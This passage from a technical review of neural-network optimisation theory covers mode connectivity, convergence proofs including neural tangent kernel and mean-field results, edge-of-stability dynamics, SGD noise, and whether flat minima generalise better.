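The proof generalises the move with two hidden units above. Each unit's outputs on the $N$ examples form a vector, so with $N+1$ units at least one vector is a linear combination of the others. Adjusting the other units' outgoing weights can therefore replace that unit's contribution without changing the network's output. The unit's incoming weights then no longer affect the output and can change freely. Repeating this turns one network's first layer into another's, unit by unit, at constant loss. With only $N$ units the argument can fail, because for some training sets a perfect fit requires the $N\times N$ matrix of unit outputs to be invertible. Swapping two units reverses the sign of its determinant, so any continuous path between the two arrangements must pass through a determinant of zero, where the fit is no longer perfect. The two branches of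 the hyperbola are the simplest case.

For CIFAR-10 the theorem requires 50,001 units in the first hidden layer. Each image has 3,072 input values, so that layer alone has 154 million weights, about 93 times as many as Zhang and colleagues' entire small Inception network. The theorem only guarantees a path to the bottom of the loss surface along which the loss never rises. Much of that path may be flat, and gradient descent does not move where the surface is flat. The theorem also holds for any labels, including random ones. In a network this wide, a path of low training loss would connect bad minima like those of Liu and colleagues to good ones, so connectivity cannot explain why SGD ends up at the good ones.

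### Paths between trained networks

Researchers have found similar paths in networks far too narrow for Nguyen's theorem to apply. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018) reports curved paths between separately trained image networks of the same architecture, using ResNets and DenseNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Training loss stayed almost constant along these paths, and test error rose slightly.

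More recently, researchers have looked for straight paths, $(1-t)\theta_A+t\theta_B$ for $t$ between 0 and 1. These usually cross a barrier. One reason is that swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function. A layer of 512 units has over $10^{1166}$ such rearrangements, and two training runs are unlikely to arrive at the same one. As *BUMP* (2026) recounts, Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that rearranging the units would be enough to keep the loss low along the straight path between two SGD solutions. The first successful demonstration needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual, though later work relaxed some of its conditions.

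The idea now extends to transformers, the architecture behind language models. Theus (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, allowed for other changes to the weights that preserve the network's function, such as rotations, and found straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 models. At larger sizes, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports a low barrier for the language model Pythia at 6.9 billion weights but a much higher one for OLMo-7B.

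It isn't clear what a low straight path between two networks implies about the loss surface. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), the usual reading is that the two networks lie in the same basin. But *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that widening networks makes low straight paths much more likely, and that the merged network's output then matches that of an ensemble of the two originals. This suggests that the two solutions need not be equivalent, since one set of weights may have room for both. These experiments also all start from networks already trained to low loss, so they reveal little about the parts of the surface that training crosses to get there.

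### From small gradients to low loss

The weakest convergence proof applies to almost any smooth loss. Suppose that the curvature is at most $\beta$ everywhere, and that the batch gradient is correct on average with variance $\sigma^2$. A step of size $\eta$ lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $\eta$, while curvature and noise can raise it by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$. For $\eta\le1/\beta$, the two effects combine to give

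$$\mathbb E[L(\theta_{t+1})]\le \mathbb E[L(\theta_t)]-\frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathbb E\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2+\frac{\beta\eta^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The loss cannot fall below zero, so the total decrease over $T$ steps is at most the starting loss. Adding up the inequalities gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2\le\frac{2L(\theta_0)}{\eta T}+\beta\eta\sigma^2 .$$

With a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the right-hand side also shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, so SGD must visit points where the gradient is close to zero. Taking a hundred times as many steps makes the bound on the squared gradient ten times smaller.

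A small gradient doesn't guarantee a low loss. In the two-weight network at $u=v=0.001$, the gradient has length 0.0014, but the loss is almost the same as at the saddle. A bad local minimum would also satisfy the bound. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, review proofs that SGD with gradually shrinking steps avoids saddles with probability 1, except in degenerate cases. They note that all such results guarantee at best a local minimum. The degenerate cases include saddles without negative curvature, like the one in the three-weight example. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful. ReLU networks have kinks, the curvature of even the two-weight loss grows without limit as the weights grow, and real training often uses steps larger than $1/\beta$.

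To get from a small gradient to a low loss, the proof needs a link between them. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition supplies one. It requires that for some $\mu>0$,

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2\ge\mu\,\big(L(\theta)-L^*\big),$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss. Wherever the loss is high, the surface must be steep, so there can be no saddles or bad minima. Without noise, the descent inequality then becomes

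$$L(\theta_{t+1})-L^*\le(1-\eta\mu)\,\big(L(\theta_t)-L^*\big).$$

Each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining excess loss, so the loss converges geometrically. With noise of constant variance, the excess falls at the same rate until it reaches a floor of about $\beta\eta\sigma^2/2\mu$. If a network can fit every example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero at the minimum, so the noise is zero there and the floor can disappear.

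The condition does not require convexity. In the two-weight network, $\tfrac12\|\nabla L\|^2$ equals $(u^2+v^2)L$, so the condition holds with $\mu=1$ wherever $u^2+v^2\ge1$, including at all the minima. It fails near the origin, and it cannot hold on the whole loss surface of any network that has a saddle. Useful theorems therefore require it only near the starting point.

*Convergence of continuous-time stochastic gradient descent* (Lugosi and Nualart, 2024) builds on a theorem of this kind that Chatterjee proved in 2022 for gradient descent without noise. The theorem uses the smallest value of $\|\nabla L\|^2/L$ within a ball of radius $r$ around the starting weights. If this value exceeds $4L(\theta_0)/r^2$, the loss falls fast enough for the weights to reach a global minimum before leaving the ball. In the two-weight network, a start at $(1.2,\,1.2)$ meets this condition with $r=0.8$,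 since the smallest ratio is 1.6 and the threshold is 0.6. Gradient descent also reaches a global minimum from $(0.1,\,0.1)$, but that start fails the condition for every radius.

Lugosi and Nualart added gradient noise to a continuous-time version of the problem. Under further conditions on the noise, the weights still converge exponentially fast, with a probability they bound from below. They note that Chatterjee verified the noiseless condition for a wide class of deep networks with suitable starting weights. They could verify the noisy version's conditions only for deep linear networks whose first layer starts at zero and whose last layer starts with large positive weights. They leave the question open for non-linear networks.

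### The neural tangent kernel

A more explicit way to establish the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition is to track the network's outputs instead of its weights. Let $r_i=f(x_i;\theta)-y_i$ be the error on example $i$, and take the loss to be $\frac1{2n}\sum_i r_i^2$. When the steps are very small, the weights follow $\dot\theta=-\nabla L$, and by the chain rule the errors follow

$$\dot r=-\frac1n K r,\qquad K_{ij}=\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta).$$

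The entry $K_{ij}$ measures how much training on example $j$ changes the output on example $i$. The matrix $K$ is the neural tangent kernel evaluated on the training data. If it stayed constant, the equation would be linear, with solution

$$r(t)=e^{-Kt/n}\,r(0).$$

The component of the error along each eigenvector of $K$ would then shrink exponentially, at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue. If the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ is positive, every error goes to zero and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition holds with $\mu=\lambda_{\min}/n$.

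Suppose two similar inputs have $K_{11}=K_{22}=1$ and $K_{12}=0.99$. The eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01, so the network corrects a shared error 199 times as fast as it learns to give the two inputs different outputs. It can still fit opposite labels, but slowly.

Whether $K$ stays constant depends on the width. *Neural Tangent Kernel*, the work that introduced the idea, *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), proved that it does when the hidden layers are infinitely wide. Take one hidden layer of $m$ units with weights of ordinary size, and divide the output by $\sqrt m$:

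$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x).$$

If every term in the sum shifts by $\delta$ in the same direction, the output shifts by $\sqrt m\,\delta$. Correcting an error of size 1 therefore requires each unit to move by only about $1/\sqrt m$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 units. The kernel is an average over the units, so it also changes by only about $1/\sqrt m$. As $m$ goes to infinity, the network fits the data while each weight barely moves.

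This proves that gradient descent reaches zero training loss in a non-linear network. The labels affect how long it takes but not whether it succeeds, which agrees with the random-label experiments. However, the proof requires a very wide network. According to Azizian and colleagues, proofs of global convergence for overparameterised networks typically need a width that grows with the square of the number of examples, although linear growth is enough for infinitely deep networks. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the square is 2.5 billion units, before any constants. Zhang and colleagues' network fitted more than 99% of the random labels with only 512 hidden units, so the theorem cannot explain why it succeeded.

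### Lazy training and feature learning

The main objection to the kernel proofs is that the network they describe learns no features. Its hidden units respond to each input almost exactly as they did with their initial random weights, and training only changes how the network combines these responses. Researchers call this lazy training, as opposed to feature learning, in which the hidden units' responses adapt to the data.

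The two-weight network can do either, depending on where it starts. Its kernel is $K=u^2+v^2$. Gradient descent with very small steps goes from $(10,\,0)$ to near $(10.0,\,0.1)$, and the kernel grows from 100 to 100.02. If it starts from $(0.1,\,0)$, it ends near $(1,\,1)$, and the kernel grows from 0.01 to 2. Both runs reach zero loss, but the network stays close to linear only in the first.

Simon and colleagues show the same effect in a network of 200 ReLU units trained to imitate one with three, by changing only a factor that multiplies the output. With a factor of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss fell. With a factor of 0.1, the units' weights grew and clustered around the three directions in the target network. They conclude that analysing linearised networks often overestimates how much data real networks need and avoids the non-convexity that makes training hard to explain.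 But they also cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a narrower task, is close to linear, so lazy training has some relevance to practice.

The defenders' reply is that infinite width does not have to mean lazy training. It depends on how the output scales with the width. Dividing by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$ gives

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x).$$

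Now a shift of $\delta$ in every term shifts the output by only $\delta$, so units must move substantially to correct an error, however many units there are. As $m$ grows, individual units stop mattering, and the network's state becomes a probability distribution $\rho$ over the possible values of $(a,w)$. In this mean-field limit, the output is an average over $\rho$, so it is linear in $\rho$. With a convex penalty, the loss is therefore convex in $\rho$, even though it was non-convex in the weights.

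That doesn't guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum, because it cannot change $\rho$ arbitrarily. It can only move the existing units, and they may all stop moving before the distribution is optimal. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) gives conditions that rule this out. If a distribution is not optimal, there is some direction in which a small additional unit would lower the loss. Chizat and Bach proved that if the initial units are spread over all directions, a form of this spread survives throughout training, so there is always some unit near the useful direction. Multiplying all of a ReLU unit's weights by $c$ multiplies its contribution by $c^2$, so a tiny unit pointing in a useful direction will grow. The distribution can therefore only converge to a global minimum.

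Chizat and Bach's theorem covers networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer, trained with exact gradients in continuous time. It assumes that training converges, and it gives neither a convergence rate nor a finite width at which the result holds. They describe the result as qualitative, though in their small experiments the limiting behaviour appeared with a modest number of units.

Extending the limit to deeper networks required another change of scaling, because under the mean-field scaling, networks of more than about four layers start with features and gradients that vanish as the width grows. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) introduced the maximal update parametrisation, which sets each layer's starting weights and step sizes so that every layer's features change as much as they can without the outputs growing without bound. It also helps practitioners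 transfer step sizes from small models to large ones.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved a counterpart of Chizat and Bach's theorem for this scaling, with any number of layers. They showed that the feature vectors $h(x_i)$ in the last hidden layer change substantially during training but stay linearly independent. If training converges, the gradient for the output weights must be zero, which means

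$$\sum_{i=1}^n \epsilon_i\,h(x_i)=0,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the derivative of the penalty on example $i$ with respect to the output. Linear independence forces every $\epsilon_i$ to be zero, so with a convex penalty every example has the lowest penalty possible. The proof needs smooth activations, such as tanh, and excludes some coincidences in the data that random inputs avoid with probability 1. In experiments with three-layer networks on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that of the four scalings they compared, only the maximal update one kept the features both changing and diverse.

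The feature-learning theorems answer the objection about features, but they prove less than the kernel proof does. The kernel proof establishes convergence, a rate and a sufficient width for networks that learn no features. The feature-learning theorems establish only that training cannot stop in the wrong place. Nobody has proved in this generality that training does converge, how long it would take, or how wide a finite network would have to be. In classification, the assumption of convergence can fail. Cross-entropy, the usual penalty, approaches zero but never reaches it, so once a network fits all the labels its weights can keep growing forever. There are also two candidate limits for networks of growing depth, and according to Simon and colleagues it is not yet clear which is the right one to study, even though they lead to qualitatively different solutions in transformers.

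### How long SGD takes to reach a global minimum

Azizian and colleagues dropped the assumptions about architecture and asked how long SGD takes to find a global minimum on a general non-convex surface. SGD with a constant step size never settles completely. Noise occasionally carries it uphill and out of a local minimum, so it eventually reaches every region, and the question is when. They proved upper and lower bounds that agree to leading order as the step size $\eta$ becomes small:

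$$\mathbb E[\tau]\approx e^{E/\eta}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of steps until SGD comes close to a global minimum, and $E$ is an energy that depends on the surface, the noise and the starting point. To leading order, halving the step size squares the average of $\tau$, so an average of 1,000 steps becomes about a million.

Their example is a surface with two horizontal dimensions and three minima in a row. The global minimum is at one end, SGD starts in the middle one, and a local minimum deeper than the middle one lies at the far end. With normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the energy is

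$$E=\frac{2\,(L_{\text{pass}}-L_{\text{far}})}{\sigma^2},$$

where $L_{\text{pass}}$ is the height of the saddle that SGD must cross to reach the global minimum, and $L_{\text{far}}$ is the loss at the far minimum. One might expect the height of the climb from the starting point to determine the time. But SGD sometimes wanders into the far minimum first, and escaping from there takes so much longer that these runs dominate the average. In 500 simulated runs for each step size, the logarithm of the time grew in proportion to $1/\eta$, at close to the predicted slope.

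Azizian and colleagues proved that the energy is zero for every starting point exactly when the surface has no bad local minima, and that the waiting time is then less than exponential in $1/\eta$. If the bad minima are all shallow, like those in Safran and Shamir's networks, the energy is correspondingly small. The landscape theorems for wide networks could therefore imply results about training time, at least where both sets of assumptions hold.

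The assumptions behind these proofs rarely hold for a real network. The hitting-time theorem requires a smooth loss, which ReLUs rule out, and the loss must rise in every direction far from the origin, which weight decay can provide. It also requires noise in every direction at every point. The gradients of $n$ examples can differ from one another in at most $n-1$ independent directions, so batch noise alone cannot satisfy this when there are more weights than examples. At a minimum that fits every example perfectly, there is no batch noise. The theorem also covers only plain SGD. In the talk *How long until SGD finds the global minimum of a non-convex function?*, Malick (2026), a co-author of the work, lists momentum and Adam among the cases still to be done.

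## How step size and gradient noise select among minima

The convergence proofs do not distinguish between global minima, although Liu and colleagues showed that some generalise much worse than others. Two properties of SGD could steer it towards particular minima. Its steps have a finite size, so it cannot settle where the loss surface curves too sharply, and its gradients are noisy. Many researchers have argued that both properties lead SGD to flat minima, and that flat minima generalise better. There is strong evidence that step size limits sharpness, but much weaker evidence that flatness causes good generalisation.

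### The limit that step size puts on sharpness

Suppose that gradient descent uses the full batch, meaning that it computes the exact gradient from all the training examples at every step. Near a minimum, let $x$ be the displacement from it along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue $\lambda$. The gradient in this direction is $\lambda x$, so one step gives

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,x_t .$$

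The displacement shrinks only if $1-\eta\lambda$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, which for positive $\lambda$ means $\lambda<2/\eta$. If $\lambda$ is larger, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. On a surface with eigenvalues 20 and 1, a step size of 0.09 multiplies the two displacements by $-0.8$ and $0.91$, so both shrink. A step size of 0.11 multiplies them by $-1.2$ and $0.89$, so gradient descent diverges in the steep direction. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, so gradient descent with step size $\eta$ cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$.

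In the two-weight network with loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, the sharpness at a minimum is $u^2+v^2$. With step size $\eta=0.5$, the largest stable sharpness is $2/\eta=4$. The minima $(1,1)$ and $(3,\tfrac13)$ give the same function, but gradient descent can settle only at the first, where the sharpness is 2. At the second, the sharpness is 9.1 and each step multiplies a small displacement by about $-3.6$.

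The standard form of momentum, with parameter $\beta$, raises the limit on sharpness to $(2+2\beta)/\eta$ (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021, *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*). At the usual setting of $\beta = 0.9$ this is $3.8/\eta$, so momentum allows sharper minima at the same step size. The full-batch limit therefore cannot by itself explain why momentum helped Liu and colleagues' networks recover from their bad starting point, unless the step size also changed.

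### Training at the edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that in full-batch training the sharpness usually rises until it reaches $2/\eta$, which they call progressive sharpening, and then stays at or just above that value. They named this regime the edge of stability. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run, so training doesn't diverge even though the step size is too large to keep the sharpness below $2/\eta$.

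In one run, they trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with $\eta=0.01$, which puts the limit at 200. When the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction, as the calculation above predicts. About 215 steps later, the oscillation was large enough to make the loss jump. On a quadratic surface the oscillation would have kept growing, but here the loss soon started falling again. In another run, they waited until training was at the edge of stability and then cut the step size by a third, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit, so the step size had evidently been keeping it from rising.

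Step size can have a very large effect on sharpness. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a VGG image network on CIFAR-10 with a close approximation to infinitely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Ordinary gradient descent would need a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to stay below the sharpness limit throughout training. With a step size of 0.16, where the limit is 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

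Cohen, Kaur and colleagues saw the same pattern in eleven other architectures and in a small transformer trained on text. The rise in sharpness was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. In the infinitely wide kernel limit, the Hessian barely changes, so sharpness does not rise. With cross-entropy, sharpness typically drops near the end of training, as the network becomes more confident.

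The usual convergence proofs do not apply at the edge of stability. The descent inequality in the previous section assumes a step size of at most one over the largest curvature, but here the step size is about twice that, so the loss can rise even without gradient noise.

Simon and colleagues report that theorists have proved that sharpness rises during training (progressive sharpening) in deep linear networks, but have no quantitative explanation for the rise in realistic, nonlinear networks.

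### Why training does not diverge

The two-weight network shows how oscillation can lower the sharpness. Substituting one gradient step into $u^2-v^2$ gives

$$u_{t+1}^2-v_{t+1}^2=(u_t^2-v_t^2)\,\big(1-\eta^2(u_tv_t-1)^2\big).$$

As long as the error $u_tv_t-1$ is nonzero but moderate in size, each step makes the two weights more equal. More equal weights mean a flatter minimum, since the sharpness at a minimum is $\sqrt{(u^2-v^2)^2+4}$. If we start at $(2,\,0.51)$ with $\eta=0.5$, the nearby minimum $(2,\,0.5)$ has a sharpness of 4.25, slightly above the limit of 4. The error alternates in sign and grows from 0.02 to 0.20 over 25 steps. By then the weights are noticeably more equal, and the oscillation dies away. Gradient descent settles near $(1.86,\,0.54)$, where the sharpness is 3.76.

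Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that much the same thing happens on a general loss surface. Let $S(\theta)$ be the sharpness and $q$ the eigenvector that goes with it, and suppose the weights have moved a distance $x$ from $\bar\theta$ along $q$. Expanding the gradient one term further than usual gives

$$\nabla L(\bar\theta+xq)\approx\nabla L(\bar\theta)+x\,S(\bar\theta)\,q+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar\theta).$$

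The second term causes the oscillation, but it changes sign with $x$, so it nearly cancels over two steps. The third term contains $x^2$, which is positive whether $x$ is positive or negative, so its effect accumulates. A step against the gradient therefore includes a small step that reduces the sharpness, and the size of this small step grows with the square of the oscillation's amplitude.

If $y$ is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, the resulting dynamics are approximately

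$$x_{t+1}\approx-(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t,\qquad y_{t+1}\approx y_t+\eta\left(\alpha-\tfrac12\|\nabla S\|^2x_t^2\right).$$

Here $\alpha=-\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$ is the rate at which following the loss gradient increases the sharpness. At first $x$ is tiny and $y$ rises steadily. Once $y$ is positive, $x$ grows exponentially, until the squared term outweighs $\alpha$ and $y$ starts to fall. When $y$ becomes negative, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle begins again. A change of variables turns these equations into the ones ecologists use to model how predator and prey populations rise and fall.

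Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to the path of a method that lowers the loss while keeping $S(\theta)\le2/\eta$. Their proof covers only one eigenvalue at the limit, and it assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that $S(\theta)$ ends just below $2/\eta$ in neural networks, but often further below it in simpler problems such as matrix factorisation. They constructed a simple function for which it ends close to the limit and proved why it does.

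### A smooth path through the oscillations

In real training several eigenvalues usually reach the limit together, and their oscillations interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided following each oscillation by averaging over them. The second term of the expanded gradient then disappears, and the average position of the weights follows

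$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla L(\theta)+\tfrac12\sigma^2(t)\,\nabla S(\theta)\right],$$

where $\sigma^2(t)$ is the variance of the oscillation and one unit of time is one step. While the sharpness is below $2/\eta$ there is no oscillation, so $\sigma^2=0$ and the path simply follows the loss gradient. At the limit, the sharpness stops rising only if the two terms balance, which requires

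$$\sigma^2=\frac{-2\,\nabla S\cdot\nabla L}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

A more general formula covers any number of eigenvalues. Cohen, Damian and colleagues call the resulting path a central flow.

In this description, the step size sets both how fast training moves along the path and the sharpness limit, which changes where the path goes. The loss along the central flow never rises. The measured loss is higher than this because an oscillation of variance $\sigma^2$ in a direction with curvature $2/\eta$ adds $\sigma^2/\eta$ on average. The loss in full-batch training can therefore go up and down while the underlying flow makes steady progress.

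Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived the flow informally and relied on experiments to test it. They ran gradient descent and the flow from the same starting weights on six architectures, including a vision transformer and the sequence model Mamba, using a subset of CIFAR-10 or a sorting task. The two usually stayed close in weight space throughout training, and the flow also predicted the variance of the oscillations. It was less accurate with very large steps, after large spikes, and in non-smooth networks, such as those using ReLU. It also tended to be more accurate with squared error than with cross-entropy. The networks were small because computing the flow takes a lot of computation.

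The same approach worked for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, although somewhat less accurately. RMSProp takes smaller steps where the gradients are large. Oscillation on sharp parts of the surface makes the gradients large, so RMSProp takes small steps there. When Cohen, Damian and colleagues removed the curvature term from the RMSProp flow, the flow went into sharper regions, took smaller steps and trained more slowly. For plain gradient descent, by contrast, the curvature term makes the loss fall more slowly at any given point.

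All these results are for full-batch training, and Simon and colleagues list the extension to stochastic methods as unfinished. They add that theorists would still have to explain how a curvature penalty changes what the network learns.

### What gradient noise does near a minimum

Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the penalty on example $i$. If SGD draws $B$ examples independently for each batch, the covariance of the batch gradient is

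$$C(\theta)=\frac1B\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\,g_i^{\top}-\nabla L\,\nabla L^{\top}\right].$$

In the one-weight example from the first section, the two derivatives at $w=0.5$ are $-4$ and 0, so with one example per batch the noise has variance 4. At the minimum, $w=1.3$, they are $-0.8$ and $0.8$, so the noise still has variance 0.64 because no single weight fits both examples.

For small steps, theorists often replace SGD with a diffusion, the mathematics of a particle that random collisions push about:

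$$d\theta=-\nabla L(\theta)\,dt+\sqrt{\eta\,C(\theta)}\;dW .$$

Here $W$ is Brownian motion and each step advances the time by $\eta$. The strength of the noise depends only on $\eta/B$, which predicts the practitioners' rule of doubling the step size when they double the batch size. But the approximation cannot hold at all settings. With the full batch, it loses its noise term and becomes a smooth descent. Cohen, Damian and colleagues point out that this describes gradient descent poorly at the edge of stability.

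The argument that noise leads to flat minima depends on how the noise varies with curvature. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$ and noise variance $c$, the diffusion fluctuates around the minimum with variance $\eta c/2\lambda$, which adds $\eta c/4$ to the average loss. If $c$ were the same everywhere, noise would raise the loss equally at sharp and flat minima. But if $c=k\lambda$ for some constant $k$, the added loss is $\eta k\lambda/4$, which is greater at sharp minima. SGD also escapes from sharp minima sooner. The hitting-time formula in the previous section gives an escape time that is roughly exponential in the height of the climb divided by $\eta c$. Doubling the curvature would double $c$ and halve the exponent, reducing the escape time to roughly its square root.

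When a network fits every example, the noise vanishes at the minimum itself, but it can still make a sharp minimum unstable. Suppose the two-weight network receives normally distributed inputs of variance 1 and each label equals its input. Near a minimum, a batch multiplies the displacement in the steep direction by $1-\eta\lambda h$, where $\lambda=u^2+v^2$ and $h$ is the average of $x^2$ over the batch. The mean of $h$ is 1 and the mean of $h^2$ is $1+2/B$, so the mean squared displacement shrinks only if

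$$\lambda<\frac{2}{\eta\,(1+2/B)} .$$

With $\eta=0.25$, the limit on sharpness is 8 for the full batch, 7.1 for batches of 16, and 2.7 for batches of one example. The limit of 2.7 excludes the minimum at $(2,\,0.5)$. These limits agree with experiments in which large steps and small batches both led SGD to flatter regions. In real networks, though, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that the sharpness under SGD does not always settle, and they could not predict its level from the step size and batch size.

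### Does noise lead to flat minima?

Earlier work often justified the assumption $C\propto H$ by identifying both matrices with the Fisher information matrix. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) argues that this identification fails for any real classifier because, with fixed labels, it requires the network to give every correct label a probability of exactly 1, which is possible only with infinite weights. The assumption also has mismatched units, since multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies the Hessian by 10 but the noise covariance by 100.

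They derived a different relationship, in which the noise covariance is approximately proportional to the average of the squares of the individual examples' curvature matrices, while the Hessian is the average of the matrices themselves. Within single fully connected layers, they found that the noise variance in a direction was proportional to its curvature raised to a power $\gamma$, and they proved that $\gamma$ lies between 1 and 2 near a minimum under certain conditions. For squared error, $\gamma$ was close to 1. For cross-entropy, it reached about 1.4, so a direction with ten times the curvature had about 25 times the noise variance.

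This supports one premise of the flat-minima argument, since noise does concentrate in steep directions. But the measurements compare directions at one point on the surface, not the different minima that the argument is about. Zhang, Yang and Tu suggest only that the extra noise might push training towards flatter regions.

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, found that noise can have the opposite effect. They started from an earlier result that SGD with small but finite steps behaves approximately as if it were minimising

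$$L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb E_B\,\|\nabla L_B(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on a batch. At a minimum the full gradient is zero, so the second term measures only gradient noise. Among minima with equal loss, SGD should therefore end at the one with the least noise, which need not be the flattest.

Xu and colleagues solved this problem exactly for deep linear networks with noisy labels, measuring curvature by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The solution is the flattest one only if the label noise is equally strong in all outputs and uncorrelated between them. Otherwise the solution is sharper, and sufficiently uneven noise can make it arbitrarily sharp.

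For example, suppose a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has to copy each input to the corresponding output. The inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the label noise has standard deviation 1 on the first output and 10 on the second. In the flattest solution, both weights on each path from input to output are 1, and the total curvature is 8. The solution with the least gradient noise has weights of 0.375 and 2.67 on the first path and 1.19 and 0.84 on the second, with a total curvature of 18.7. The two solutions differ because the first hidden unit is also connected to the noisy second output. That connection has zero weight, but its gradient is the noisy error multiplied by the hidden unit's activity, so making the unit less active reduces the noise. A large weight to the less noisy first output makes up for the lower activity and adds little noise.

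Xu and colleagues also found in experiments that uneven label noise led to sharper solutions in ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, the sharpening stopped, which confirms that batch noise was causing it. They suggest that the same effect may occur in language models, because the next word is much easier to predict in some places than in others.

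Their theory covers small steps, so it does not describe training at the edge of stability. It is also of little use for image networks that fit every label, because their gradient noise is zero at every such minimum. In networks that cannot fit all their data, however, SGD noise does not always favour flat minima.

### Training without gradient noise

Full-batch training, which has no gradient noise, can generalise as well as SGD, though not with ordinary settings. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and changed the full-batch procedure in stages until it matched SGD.

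| Training procedure | Weight updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, with a new step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added, step size doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on smaller blocks of images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

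Gradient clipping limits how far the weights can move in one step. The gradient penalty is the second term of the formula that Xu and colleagues used, computed on fixed blocks of images instead of random batches. It therefore replaces an effect that SGD's noise would otherwise produce.

About nine-tenths of the original gap closed before Geiping and colleagues added the penalty. Much of SGD's apparent advantage therefore came from making 390 times as many updates and from having settings that suited it. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradient was not an adequate substitute. Noise of a fixed size lowered the accuracy to 61.41%, and noise proportional to the gradient raised it only to 79.25%.

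These runs still used random data augmentation. To remove this randomness too, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images. On the unaltered images, full-batch training reached 89.17%, better than SGD with default settings (84.32%) but slightly worse than with tuned settings (90.07%).

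So gradient noise is not necessary for good generalisation, at least on this dataset. It may still matter in ordinary training, because the penalty that closed the last two percentage points imitates the noise's average effect. Adding the same penalty to SGD brought no significant gain, as expected if SGD already has that effect.

### Does flatness cause good generalisation?

The idea that flat minima generalise better goes back at least to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. The usual argument is that the loss surface for new examples resembles the training surface but is slightly shifted. A shift of 0.1 along a direction with curvature 2 raises the loss by 0.01, while the same shift with curvature 200 raises it by 1. Flatness also appears in some PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds, because random changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly at a flat minimum.

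Keskar and colleagues popularised the idea in 2016, when they reported that training with large batches led to both sharper minima and worse generalisation. According to Geiping and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues compared many possible predictors of generalisation in 2019 and found measures based on flatness the most promising. However, these are correlations, and a larger batch also means fewer updates for a fixed number of passes over the data. Hoffer and colleagues showed in 2017 that better settings reduced the harm from moderately large batches, and in Geiping and colleagues' experiments, longer training alone recovered 12 points.

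Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2017. Multiplying all the weights going into a ReLU unit by a positive number $c$ and dividing those going out by $c$ leaves the network's function unchanged, but can make the sharpness arbitrarily large. In the two-weight network, going from $(1,1)$ to $(10,\,0.1)$ raises the sharpness from 2 to 100. The population error does not change, so sharpness alone cannot determine how well a network generalises. Xu and colleagues extended the proof to a wide class of weight changes that leave the loss unchanged.

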